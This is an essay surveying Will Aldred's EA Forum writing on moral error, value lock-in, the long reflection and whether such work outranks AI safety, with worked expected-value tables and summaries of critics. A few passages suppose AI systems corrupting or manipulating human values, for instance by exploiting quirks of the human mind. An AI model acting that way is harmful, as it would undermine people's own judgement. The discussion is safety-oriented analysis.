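# Will Aldred on moral error, the long reflection and AI strategy

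## Moral error and what Aldred has written about it

Will Aldred, who writes about AI strategy on the EA Forum, argues that humanity could survive advanced AI and still lose most of what its future could be worth by settling permanently on mistaken values. He thinks people should start planning for this now, while the danger of extinction is still unsolved.

Aldred is a moderator of the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. He used to work at Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. He has also described his earlier move from research on nuclear weapons risk to AI strategy and governance.

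*Will Aldred's Quick takes* (2022), his running page of short posts, opens with an argument for such a move. On 21 July 2022 he compared two possible dates for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. If the risk of nuclear conflict is 0.5% a year and transformative AI is 50 years away, the chance of a conflict before it arrives is 1 − 0.995^50, or about 22%. If it is 15 years away, the chance is about 7%. Other dangers therefore matter less the sooner transformative AI comes, provided that it changes the world so much that they no longer apply in the same way. Michael Aird, whose conversations with Aldred had helped to inspire the post, thought this condition was at least 50% likely to be roughly true, but far from certain. He pointed out that some people who pushed for democracy or the abolition of slavery before the industrial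 revolution had effects that outlasted it. The example is also relevant to Aldred's later writing, because work on humanity's values is useful only if its effects survive the arrival of AI.

Two more pieces followed that month: a short post suggesting that funders concerned with the long-term future hold back most of their money until transformative AI is close or the strategy is clearer, and Aldred's *AI timelines by bio anchors* (2022), a collection of links on one method of forecasting AI. In September 2023 he described a mismatch between two groups working on AI risk. The five or so policy people he had spoken to mostly wanted to make sure every big lab paid for safety work. Technical researchers doubted that any realistic amount of safety work would be enough, and some wanted a global slowdown.

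Aldred's main text on this subject is the *Long Reflection Reading List*, an annotated list of other people's writing that he posted on 24 March 2024 and last updated on 5 June. Two months before he posted it, the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had written that he wanted more people to learn about this area. Aldred tried to, then made the list to make it easier for others. In it he claims that the area may deserve priority over ordinary AI safety work. He gives his reasoning in a one-sentence footnote, which he calls "a crude simplification" of a model he had no time to write up.

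In July 2024 he added a short post announcing a week of Metaculus questions about the world five years after AGI (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). In it, Aldred put his "p(doom)", the forum's shorthand for the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, at around 60%, and said that more important changes lie ahead if humanity avoids extinction. The rest of his writing on the subject consists of comments under other people's posts, some of them on LessWrong, a related discussion site, where he writes as _will_. Aldred has published a reading list, short posts and comments, but no finished essay that sets out the whole argument.

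### Four terms the argument needs

An existential risk is a risk of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. A pandemic that killed everyone would be one case, and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be another, even with billions of people alive under it. Readers often take the phrase to mean only extinction. Correcting another writer on this point, MacAskill noted that with 20 percentage points of existential risk, the chance of survival could be higher than 80%, because humanity can survive some existential catastrophes. Writers in this field use "trajectory change" for a lasting change in how good the future is, given that humanity survives.

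Value lock-in is when certain values become effectively permanent. MacAskill described two ways it could happen in Toby Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion on the EA Forum. The first is through institutions that AGI enforces, perhaps under rulers whom AI keeps alive indefinitely. The second could occur if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, since whoever settles one first could then preserve their values there permanently. MacAskill thought lock-in this century "quite a bit more likely" than extinction, while Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, had the opposite gut reaction, and neither gave a calculation. Mogensen said that he had not thought about it much and that a lot depends on what counts as lock-in.

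Mogensen's other point in that exchange, which matters more for Aldred's case, is that extinction is permanent, whereas improvements to a society's values may fade over the centuries unless something fixes them in place. Mistakes may fade in the same way. A society that adopts bad values and drops them three generations later has done harm, but it has not lost most of its potential.

The long reflection is a proposed answer to the danger of early lock-in, a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what to do with its future before taking irreversible steps. The idea is most closely associated with Toby Ord, the author of *The Precipice* (2020), and MacAskill. A civilisation in a long reflection might, for example, be able to fill other star systems with digital minds but wait until it had decided whether that would be good. Early discussions mentioned 10,000 years or more.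 On LessWrong, _will_ read this as a claim about how long a wait would be worthwhile, not a forecast of how long moral philosophy will take. Aldred reports that some people in more recent discussions take seriously a reflection of only weeks, with very fast AIs doing most of the thinking.

Intent alignment means that an AI is trying to do what its operators want, whether or not what they want is good. If a government asks an intent-aligned AI to design an obedient underclass, the AI tries to design one. Most technical safety work aims at intent alignment or something near it, and failing at it could be fatal. But achieving it would not change the operators' values. Wei Dai and Daniel Kokotajlo compiled a list of 35 routes to AI catastrophe, and _will_ makes the related point that many of them involve something other than intent alignment going wrong.

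### MacAskill's draft on moral error

A year after Aldred published his reading list, MacAskill gave a name to the outcome that worries him. On 17 March 2025 he posted "Moral error as an existential risk", a draft from a planned series called "Better Futures". He posted it unfinished partly because of the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), in which users argued over whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures in which we survive.

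MacAskill uses "moral error" for a future in which most of those alive approve of their civilisation, even though it has lost an enormous amount of value, because they want the wrong things. It is a kind of "mistopia", a society only a small fraction as good as it could have been. A mistopia could still contain far more happiness than suffering and be much better than the world today. Moral error seems to him the most likely kind of mistopia.

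MacAskill looks for such errors by going through unresolved disputes in moral philosophy and asking, for each, how much a civilisation would lose by acting on the wrong answer. He thinks that just imagining slavery or torture becoming respectable again would give too short a list, because history has probably shown us only a few of the possible moral catastrophes.

MacAskill says the idea of a "wrong answer" does not require moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. He gives a subjectivist version, in which my claim that X is morally better than Y is true exactly when I would prefer X to Y after enough time to reflect on my preferences in ideal conditions. The future then suffers moral error, as I use the words, if it misses most of the value it could have had, judged by those reflective preferences. For example, someone might give no thought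 to digital minds today but would care about them a great deal after long reflection. A future built on her present opinion could be a disaster by her own reflective standard. The idea does not require utilitarianism either. MacAskill relies on utilitarian theories because they make it easy to see how large a loss is.

His first example concerns wellbeing. Hedonists think a life goes well to the extent that its experiences are pleasant. Preference-satisfaction theorists think it goes well when the person gets what they want, and objective list theorists think it goes well when it contains certain goods, such as knowledge or friendship, whether or not they bring pleasure. Today the three theories have much the same practical implications. Money, education and health help people on all three, and people tend to want and enjoy the things on the objective list.

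That agreement may depend on the kind of beings we are. A very advanced civilisation could design its inhabitants and ask which design yields the most wellbeing per unit of resources. A hedonist might choose "happiness machines", blissful beings with no autonomy or growth. A preference theorist might choose beings whose wishes take almost no resources to grant, while an objective list theorist would want neither design.

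MacAskill puts no figures on the gap, but it could be huge. Suppose the energy that supports one human-like life could produce a thousand times as much pleasure in happiness machines. A hedonist would then judge a future of human-like lives to be about a thousandth as good as it could have been, while an objective list theorist would see almost nothing of value in a future of machines. Each would call the other's civilisation a mistopia, even though the inhabitants of both might be perfectly content. A civilisation that split its resources evenly between the two kinds of being would keep roughly half the attainable value on either theory, assuming that value grows in proportion to resources. This fits a qualification in the draft, where MacAskill says he thinks heavy losses are especially likely if decision-makers commit entirely to a single view.

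His example of digital beings has two parts, and the first is political. If digital beings have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake, then perhaps they should have every right that humans have, including the vote. Denying them the vote would create second-class citizens, even if their designers had made them willing servants. But digital beings can multiply quickly. Without limits on population growth, they would soon outnumber humans, and giving them the vote would hand them control of society. If what is valuable depends on distinctively human preferences that digital beings do not share, almost all value could then be lost.

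The second layer is welfare, which is at stake even if digital beings never vote. If a society wrongly denies them moral status, it may give them much worse lives than they should have. Wrongly granting it may make human lives worse for the sake of things that cannot be harmed.

We cannot count on the victims of a moral error to point it out. MacAskill observes that much of the moral progress of recent centuries came about because women, enslaved people and others could argue for themselves, and that progress has been halting for animals and future generations, who cannot. Digital workers might be in an even worse position, because their builders can design them to endorse the lives they have. A miserable underclass might then campaign against its own liberation. I find this the most troubling part of the draft, because we would lose the usual sign that something has gone wrong.

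The examples show that a civilisation acting on the wrong view could lose most of the value available, but not how likely a civilisation is to do so. MacAskill says only that he does not expect humanity to solve the problem by default. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he concluded that nobody knows enough about the best future to aim straight at it, and that locking in today's best guesses could make some errors permanent before we can see them.

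### Two comments on the draft

One commenter agreed that anti-realists should worry about moral error but thought realists should worry more. If morality depends on what we would want after reflection, a century of thinking might bring us close to the conclusions we would reach in a billion years. If there is an independent moral truth, a century might leave us far from it, and even a superintelligence might find it hard to discover. To illustrate, the commenter gave a 100-year reflection a 90% chance of avoiding massive error if anti-realism is true and perhaps 40% if realism is.

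These odds are illustrative, not calculated, and the 90% assumes that reflection reaches a stable answer. Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist who had replied to Aldred's reading list a year earlier, doubts that it always does. Small changes in how a person reflects, such as the order in which they hear the arguments, could lead to different conclusions, and some people might always remain unsure. If so, a century of reflection could end in a firm answer that people would have rejected had they reflected slightly differently, and it is unclear whether that counts as an error.

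The same commenter found a mistake in another of MacAskill's examples. MacAskill compares a population of varied lives with an equally large population of identical ones, each better by a tiny amount, and says that choosing variety would be a massive error if the standard impartial theories are right. But the error would be small, because the varied population gives up only that tiny amount per life. Choosing the identical lives could still be a grave error if variety matters a great deal.

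A different commenter objected to the name, arguing that many of the draft's "moral" errors involve mistakes of knowledge and reasoning. False beliefs lead to worse morality, the commenter said, and bad morality makes it easier to believe convenient falsehoods. The commenter accepted that lock-in of this general kind is a danger, but suspected that a community with more training in ethics than in epistemology, the study of knowledge, would be too quick to treat the problem as an ethical one.

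MacAskill's draft does discuss errors of fact. For example, a civilisation that wrongly thought it could not reach other stars might never build the larger, good civilisation it could have built. He expects some pressure against such errors, since accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. But that pressure may be too weak, and at times the pressure may favour false beliefs instead. He suggests that false religious beliefs may have helped large societies to trust and cooperate.

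This reply is more convincing about starships than about minds. A civilisation will probably discover a mistake about propulsion when it tries to travel, but it may never discover that it is wrong about whether its digital workers can suffer, because they will do the work either way and will say they are happy if their makers designed them to. Whether they suffer is arguably a question of fact, so the commenter has a point about the label. But a society can get this fact wrong without harming itself, which makes the error as hard to correct as a mistake about values.

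## The case for putting the long reflection ahead of AI safety work

Effective altruists often rank problems by importance (how much good solving them would do), neglectedness (how few people already work on them) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would produce). In March 2024 Aldred used these criteria to compare work on the long reflection with "regular AI safety". He claimed that the long reflection is more important, "significantly more neglected" and about as tractable, which makes it "perhaps the highest priority EA cause area". He includes the governance of superintelligent AI in this area, so his claim covers institutions as well as moral philosophy.

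### The 1/99 calculation

Aldred's footnote on importance compares extinction, a middling future and a great future. If extinction has a value of 0, a great future has a value of 100, and a middling future is worth 1% of a great one, then going from extinction to the middling future gains 1, and going from the middling future to the great one gains 99. The first step is therefore worth 1/99 of the second.

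Aldred assumes the 1% figure without arguing for it, and a lot depends on it. If a middling future were worth 10% of a great one, the ratio would be 1/9, and at 50% the two steps would be equal. MacAskill's examples of moral error give some reason to think the gap could be very large, but they do not establish a number.

*Better Futures*, from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill works, contains a similar calculation that also includes the chance of survival. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of that value (20% × 10%). Ensuring that survivors reached the best feasible future would add 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as much.

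Both calculations compare complete solutions, but anyone choosing what to work on can expect to make only a small difference. The following example uses Aldred's values of 0, 1 and 100 and his July 2024 p(doom) of about 60%, but the example itself is not his. It treats doom as worth nothing.

Suppose doom is worth 0, a middling future 1 and a great future 100. If survivors are certain to get only a middling future, cutting the chance of doom from 60% to 59% adds 0.01 × 1, or 0.01. Leaving doom at 60% and raising the survivors' chance of a great future from 0% to 1% adds 0.4 × 0.01 × 99, or 0.396, which is about 40 times as much. But survival is worth more when survivors have better prospects. If they have a 10% chance of a great future, the average surviving future is worth 10.9, and cutting the chance of doom by one percentage point adds 0.109.

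| Survivors' default chance of a great future | Gain from one point less doom | Gain from one point more chance of greatness |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.010 | 0.396 |
| 10% | 0.109 | 0.396 |
| 20% | 0.208 | 0.396 |
| 39% | 0.396 | 0.396 |
| 60% | 0.604 | 0.396 |

The two gains are equal when survivors already have about a 39% chance of a great future. With Aldred's values, this break-even point is always about one percentage point below the chance of survival. At a p(doom) of 90%, it would be 9%. So someone more worried about doom than Aldred needs to be more pessimistic about survivors' prospects to reach his ranking.

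The ranking also depends on the value of the middling future. If it were worth 30 instead of 1, lowering the chance of doom by one percentage point would add at least 0.30, while raising the chance of greatness by one point would add 0.28. Preventing doom would then rank higher whatever the default chance of greatness.

The table also simplifies by treating doom as zero. Forethought's *Better Futures* points out that a future under misaligned AI is very unlikely to be worth exactly nothing. A slightly positive value would hardly change the table, but if doom involved suffering on a huge scale, its value could be far below zero, and preventing it would matter much more.

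Aldred's ranking therefore depends on two things he doesn't address in his footnote: how likely survivors are to reach a great future by default, and how many resources it takes to change each probability by a percentage point.

### What survivors would get by default

In *Odds of recovering values after collapse?*, Aldred (2022) had already asked a related question about a different kind of disaster. He asked forum users to imagine 100 worlds in which 90% of people die and technology later recovers, and to estimate in how many of them humanity's values would end up worse, similar or better in the long run. His own answer was 50 worse, 20 similar and 30 better.

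Another user, Jack_S, had discussed this in a reading group and guessed 55 better and 45 worse. Jack_S thought survivors would inherit some of the moral progress made so far, but that today's values may be the result of unusual luck and a second run of history might produce a lasting fascist or theocratic world order. These guesses are about collapse, so we can't infer from them how a world with advanced AI would turn out. But they show that Aldred did not expect good values to return automatically along with technology.

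In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI*, Bentham's Bulldog argues from history that we should expect serious moral errors. Nearly every past society committed atrocities, often without recognising them, and it would be suspicious if this had stopped just before our own time. He thinks we lose more expected value from moral errors than from extinction. The historical record makes it easy to believe that a future civilisation will do something terrible, but it is weaker evidence that the error will be permanent or will eliminate 99% of the future's potential value.

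The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested the more hopeful possibility that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. If so, those that survived would have a high chance of a great future, and getting civilisations through the dangerous period would matter most. This would support Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule of thumb, which is that people trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

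MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against this principle in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the futures that avoid it, with catastrophe itself set at zero. An action that changes these from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ changes expected value by

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving futures in which no catastrophe happens. Maxipok leaves out the second term, which would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and if nothing we did could produce anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy.

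They give an example where ignoring the second term leads to the wrong choice. A world government could reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but it would lock in more authoritarian rule and make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without this government is worth 100, rejecting it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, but following Maxipok would mean accepting it.

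*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three defences of Dichotomy. One is Bostrom's suggestion that surviving societies will converge on something near the best. MacAskill and Assadi answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. Another is that there is a low limit on how good things can get, so a peaceful solar system full of happy people would already be almost as good as possible. They reply that there seems to be no matching limit on how bad things can get, so bad futures could still vary enormously in value.

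The remaining defence is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the others that any future without them is worth almost nothing. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they point out that several groups might divide space among themselves. If only some groups used their share well, the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes, and a small change in the shares would matter.

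A commenter on the EA Forum objected that critics of Maxipok had made it too strict. Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, so a few counterexamples do not refute it. Critics need to show that another rule would lead to better choices in practice. The commenter also thought that most lock-ins that move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value otherwise available. Those lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so people following Maxipok would already try to prevent them.

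This objection doesn't undermine Aldred's argument. If his middling future is permanent, it loses 99% of humanity's potential and is an existential catastrophe on the usual definition, so a follower of Maxipok could accept his whole case for the long reflection. MacAskill and Assadi need their stronger claim to cover milder losses, like the 5% in their example, but Aldred only needs people to stop treating extinction as the main form of existential risk.

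### If aliens would use the space

Human extinction would be less bad if someone else later made good use of the space humanity left empty. In another footnote, Aldred guesses that a light cone settled by aliens would be worth about 30% as much, by our values, as one settled by humans. He calls the figure "highly uncertain". He had discussed the question privately with others but had no published analysis to cite.

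If aliens settled all the space that humans would have used, extinction would lose 70% of the value instead of all of it. If they settled half, it would lose 85%. In Tremlett's symposium, Maxime Riché cited his own estimate that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources. With Aldred's 30%, the loss would be about 75%. Riché's estimate assumes evidential decision theory, which treats our choices as evidence about what similar civilisations will choose. Without that assumption, the share of resources recovered could be much lower.

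The discount does not apply if a misaligned AI kills everyone and takes the space for itself, because aliens would not get it. The value of that future would depend on the AI's goals, and nobody can estimate it from a guess about aliens. Aldred does not say how much of his 60% consists of such cases, so we cannot simply add 30% to the value of doom in the worked example.

Where the discount does apply, it could mean that surviving and then settling permanently for a middling future would be worse than leaving the space to aliens. Suppose that Aldred's 30% refers to the average human future, and that humanity has a 10% chance of a great future if it survives. The average human future is then worth 10.9 and an alien one about 3.3, which is more than three times the value of a middling human future. This strengthens the case for improving the futures in which we survive, but the calculation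 combines two rough guesses that Aldred never put together.

### Does it matter how soon AI arrives?

Aldred argued in 2022 that other risks shrink as transformative AI gets closer. This supports working on AI rather than something else, but it does not favour the long reflection over AI safety, since both are about the arrival of AI.

Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, argued in Tremlett's symposium that if extinction is both near and likely, work on humanity's long-term direction will probably not have time to make a difference. This is a serious problem for anyone who shares Aldred's p(doom) and also expects AI soon, and it may even favour putting safety work first.

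Michael Aird's point that some efforts outlast such a transition is a partial answer. In a longer comment from 2021, which he copied into Aldred's Quick takes, he suggested that work on how institutions make decisions might still help years after transformative AI arrives.

Aird added that a forecast could help people doing such work. If campaigners for democracy or abolition had known where industrialisation would begin, they could have concentrated on the countries about to become powerful. This makes early work on values more promising, but weakens Aldred's reason for discounting other causes, because the effects of those causes might also outlast the transition.

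### Why so few people work on it

The area seems neglected. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* estimates that around ten people work specifically on improving the odds of a near-best future, though it notes that other work often improves those odds as a side effect.

Wei Dai, whose posts make up much of Aldred's section on AI and philosophy, called this neglect "one of the most important puzzles of our time". Writing under Aldred's list, he asked why more people weren't putting money or effort into these problems out of self-interest, given that AGI could plausibly be only a few years away. He was also surprised that academics showed so little interest in questions he found fascinating in themselves.

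Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, offered five explanations:

- Many people expect AI to be important but think that a radical transformation is far off or will never happen.
- Others say they expect one but treat it as a distant abstraction.
- Established researchers, especially academics, rarely change fields in response to events, though they may relabel what they already do. New people have not had enough time to enter.
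- Altruists who look into the area often decide that AIs or future people can handle most of it, and that other work is more urgent and easier to advance.
- There are no clear projects ready to start.

These explanations affect Aldred's ranking differently. If people stay away because they underestimate AI or because academic careers are slow to change, a newcomer may find important work that nobody has done. If they stay away because there are no clear projects, the neglect partly reflects low tractability, and it would be a mistake to count it as a separate advantage. If they are right that AIs can settle the questions later, starting now is also less valuable.

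### Can anyone improve the long-term future on purpose?

Aldred says that the area is about as tractable as AI safety but does not argue for this claim. Davidmanheim (2025) challenged it most directly a year later, in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*. He argued that we know the most plausible causes of extinction and can at least avoid bringing many of them about. But he saw "no singular control knob" for the value of the future, and little historical evidence about how to guide a civilisation over thousands of years. He argued that most interventions might help in some plausible futures and do harm in others.

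A moderate risk of doing harm could reverse Aldred's ranking. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of raising survivors' chance of greatness by one percentage point and a 40% chance of lowering it by one point. On average it adds a fifth of a point, worth about 0.079 in the worked example. That would still be worth nearly eight times as much as lowering the chance of doom by one point if survivors had no chance of greatness by default, but preventing doom would be the better choice if they had a 10% chance.

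Two respondents thought AI would make the future easier to steer. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, argued that we could build powerful AI agents with stable, well-understood goals, and that those goals would predictably shape the future. Derek Shiller argued that past attempts to set a lasting course failed because people's goals drifted and unexpected events intervened, and that better technology could help institutions keep their goals.

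Davidmanheim replied to John that giving powerful agents well-understood goals is what AI alignment is about, so John's argument was a reason to invest in alignment. He added that powerful agents with simple goals would almost certainly produce a terrible outcome. His first point exposes a weakness in Aldred's comparison. Aldred's footnote counts only the effect of "regular AI safety" on the chance of survival, but if steering the future depends on reliable AI, some of that work also improves what survivors can achieve.

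MacAskill gave a more practical reason for optimism in Tremlett's symposium. A decade earlier, work on AI takeover and engineered pathogens had also seemed intractable, and he had been very sceptical about AI takeover. Research and new organisations later made both areas much easier to work in. He thinks an unexplored area deserves at least enough investment to find out how tractable it is. The history he describes supports that conclusion, but it does not show that work on the long reflection is already as tractable as AI safety.

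## What a long reflection needs and how it could fail

Davidmanheim's doubts about tractability are easier to assess once we know what the work would involve. The headings of Aldred's reading list, read in order, come close to a plan for a long reflection, though he never set one out. They start with what the reflection should aim at and what could corrupt it, then cover the period around AGI, when time may be short, and end with the institutions that would sustain the process. At several points in the list, he says he looked for readings and found none.

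One reader thought Aldred had oversold his reading list by promising to take people to the frontier of public knowledge. Philosophers have written thousands of papers on the nature of morality, but the reader complained that Aldred's readings on it all come from effective altruists and the closely related rationalist community. The complaint is fair for the philosophy but weaker for the questions about institutions, some of which hardly anyone seems to have studied.

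### A goal that leaves the answer open

People need some idea of what they are reflecting towards, but committing to one ideal society in advance would defeat the purpose of reflecting. In the "Better Futures" series from Forethought, MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state of the world from which society can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and many possible futures would still be open. He counts the long reflection as one proposal for a viatopia. Aldred likewise leaves for later problems such as the moral status of digital minds and the ethics of infinite worlds. He calls a successful reflection a "meta-solution" that would let people solve them.

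Even a successful reflection may end with people wanting different things. Aldred asks whether each person should then get a small part of the light cone arranged to suit them, or whether society should combine everyone's preferences into one shared future. He couldn't find any substantial discussion of this question. A commenter, niplav, pointed out that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem makes combining preferences difficult. If a non-random voting rule allows at least three outcomes to win, it either gives one person the whole decision or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting what they want. Choosing that person by lottery removes the incentive to lie, but one person still decides for everyone. niplav hoped that AI voters able to inspect one another's reasoning could do better.

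Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examined the other option, dividing up resources, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose most people want a world like ours without its worst problems, while a small group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the small group every other galaxy within reach, and each would get a future close to the best by its own standards. Arguments like this led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, given survival, from below 1% of what it might be to 5–10% by 2025.

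Trade only helps if somebody has the right goals. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a small minority might be enough, possibly as few as one person in a million.

### Would people who reflected agree?

They place their hopes in a minority because they doubt most people would converge on the right view, even with plenty of time to think. Humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so today's agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after a great deal of it. Similarly, two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart.

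AI advice could remove factual errors and bad logic, but people would still choose their advisers. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put that outlook into practice. Other people might get excellent advice and ignore it. For example, someone may suspect that countless years of ethical reflection would lead them to stop favouring their partner over strangers, but still buy their partner a birthday present.

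Forethought's main argument applies whether or not moral realism is true. If there is an objective moral truth, it would probably strike most people as alien, and those who learned it might not want to act on it. If there is none, people have no single correct view to converge on. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, seeking the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. There are so many possible experiences that they would be unlikely to pick the same ones, and each might think the other was wasting most of the universe.

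Gloor's comment under Aldred's list raises a similar doubt about a single person. He imagines an ideal retreat for thinking, comfortable and staffed by a superintelligent adviser. A visitor could run experiments in virtual reality, talk to simulated philosophers, and find out what they would have valued if they had read different books first. But each option calls for a judgement. The visitor would have to decide whether other people should be there, since loneliness might distort their thinking, and so might sympathy for friends. They would also have to decide whether to enhance their own mind, and whether they would trust the enhanced version's conclusions. The adviser cannot settle these questions neutrally, because it needs some view of how to do philosophy before it can give advice.

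Gloor adds that nobody in the retreat is poor, ill or in danger. Many committed altruists formed their values in response to urgent suffering, and people may form different values once every urgent problem is solved or on hold. He doesn't claim that these values would be worse. He concludes that people must at some point commit to certain principles, and that some can reasonably do so before the reflection starts. Anyone qualified to design the procedure may also be qualified to reach some moral conclusions directly.

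Gloor and Forethought agree that people who reflect need not all reach the same conclusions. Moorhouse and MacAskill look to bargains between people who end up disagreeing. But if Gloor is right, the views each person brings to the bargain depend on the reflection procedure they followed, so the designers of that procedure have a lot of influence over the result. Nobody has run anything like his retreat, and the size of the effect is a guess. Still, a society that plans to reflect before choosing already makes some choices when it decides who takes part and what they hear first.

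### Corruption from within

In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai compares human values to a machine learning system. Such systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An AI could therefore corrupt its users' values while trying to help them, for example by presenting them with unfamiliar choices faster than their moral intuitions can adjust.

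In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objects to the name "long reflection" because it suggests that people mainly lack time to think. He lists eight flaws that he expects to be hard to fix even with AI help. For instance, people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and overrate their ability at both. They also care a great deal about status but hardly ever discuss this when planning the future. His hope is that humanity has made some progress on such flaws over a very long time, although he finds it mysterious how. One commenter doubted that status-seeking is simply a flaw, since it motivates so much of what people do.

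Toby Ord replied under *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he sees Dai's idea and his own as parts of the same thing. They disagree about the order. Ord would first make humanity safe from existential risk and then reflect. Dai thinks humanity will not be safe until it has largely corrected itself, because flawed people could take a wrong turn early or end the process too soon out of overconfidence. Ord expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. That is plausible if the reflection lasts thousands of years, but much less so if it lasts weeks.

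Some people will not want to correct themselves at all. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus (2024) is most worried about malevolent traits, such as sadism and psychopathy, and about fanatical ideologies. These ideologies typically forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. Some people with malevolent urges would get rid of them if they could, but others approve of their urges and regard empathy as weakness.

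Malevolent people and fanatics may also want others to suffer, for enjoyment or as punishment. This makes them harder to trade with, as Althaus explained in a later comment. A selfish AI developer might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient training method that causes much less suffering, but someone who wants the suffering has little reason to accept. The division of galaxies works because each group can tolerate what the other does with its share, but it would be a catastrophe if one group planned to fill its galaxies with victims.

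### Manipulation from outside

Dai's 2018 post also asks how to defend human values against AIs that try to corrupt them. He thinks an AI with simple goals, or one serving a user who believes their values are simple, would have a substantial advantage in such a contest over an AI whose user is morally uncertain. Presumably this is because the first AI has clearly defined values to protect, while the second has to leave room for its user to change their mind.

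Gloor suggests that attackers could simulate someone's reflection in order to influence its outcome. Even without an attacker, the process could go wrong if people ask an AI for arguments that persuade almost everyone, because the AI may find some that work by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a piece of candy so delicious that people who taste it would give up all their other values for more. To them, the change might feel like being convinced by a moral argument.

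Participants need to stay open to good arguments against their values while resisting manipulation, and neither Dai nor Gloor offers a reliable way to tell the two apart. Participants who defended themselves by refusing to hear dangerous arguments would become more like Althaus's fanatics.

### How long it could last, and whether it should happen at all

In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson quotes early estimates of how long the reflection would last, which range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years. In his reply to Dai, Ord said that thousands of years would be ideal. He calculates that humanity could wait up to millions of years before losing an appreciable fraction of the future.

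"Long reflection" covers two quite different proposals. Ord meant the reflection to come before superintelligence, with narrower and safer tools to help. Aldred mentions a reflection of only weeks, which needs very capable AIs first and depends on their being good at philosophy. That version comes from private discussions, so nobody outside them can check the reasoning.

Humanity may not get to choose between them if AI progress becomes very fast. Aldred highlights MacAskill's suggestion of a tripwire to warn the world of an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In 2024, Aldred knew of only one leading AI company, OpenAI, that had said how it would use AGI.

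Hanson objects to the slow version, mainly because of the enforcement it would need. Many small choices push society in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would require a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear war or pandemics. People would grow used to a static society, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to avoid.

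Ord calls the charge that society would have to stand still a straw man. He says only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, would have to wait until people judged each one worthwhile and safe enough. This answers the charge but leaves two difficulties. The gradual drift that Hanson describes would continue along with ordinary change, and holding back even a few technologies for thousands of years would require every capable country to comply. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be the better way to keep humanity safe.

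A reply to Hanson in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a discussion on the EA Forum, attributes the dispute to different values, since Hanson is not trying to make the future good by present human standards. That may explain his lack of enthusiasm for a long reflection, but someone who shared Ord's values could still accept Hanson's argument about enforcement.

Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, doubts that a society shielded from competition would think well. People who misunderstand the world do worse in war, trade and engineering, which reward careful reasoning that is also useful in ethics. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or because believers shame everyone else. If growth stopped as well, people could get richer only at one another's expense and would have more reason to produce moral propaganda. MacAskill had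 suggested treating migration as evidence of which societies are better, but also that the world might need to limit any country's population. Larks points out that such limits could close the most attractive countries to newcomers.

Larks would rather reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles space. Ord's version already permits growth, so they disagree only about settling space. Early settlement could lock in values, as MacAskill described, and it would favour whoever was least willing to wait.

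EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* mentions another difficulty with making humanity safe first and reflecting afterwards. Measures that reduce existential risk may also close off moral options. For example, a worldwide surveillance system that stopped people from building biological weapons could also be used to suppress dissent, which would leave little of the reflection the system was meant to protect.

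### Promises between rivals

Aldred thinks some problems of institutional design, such as how to govern settlements light-years apart, can wait until the reflection. But he thinks democratic control of AI and credible promises between countries have to be in place from the start.

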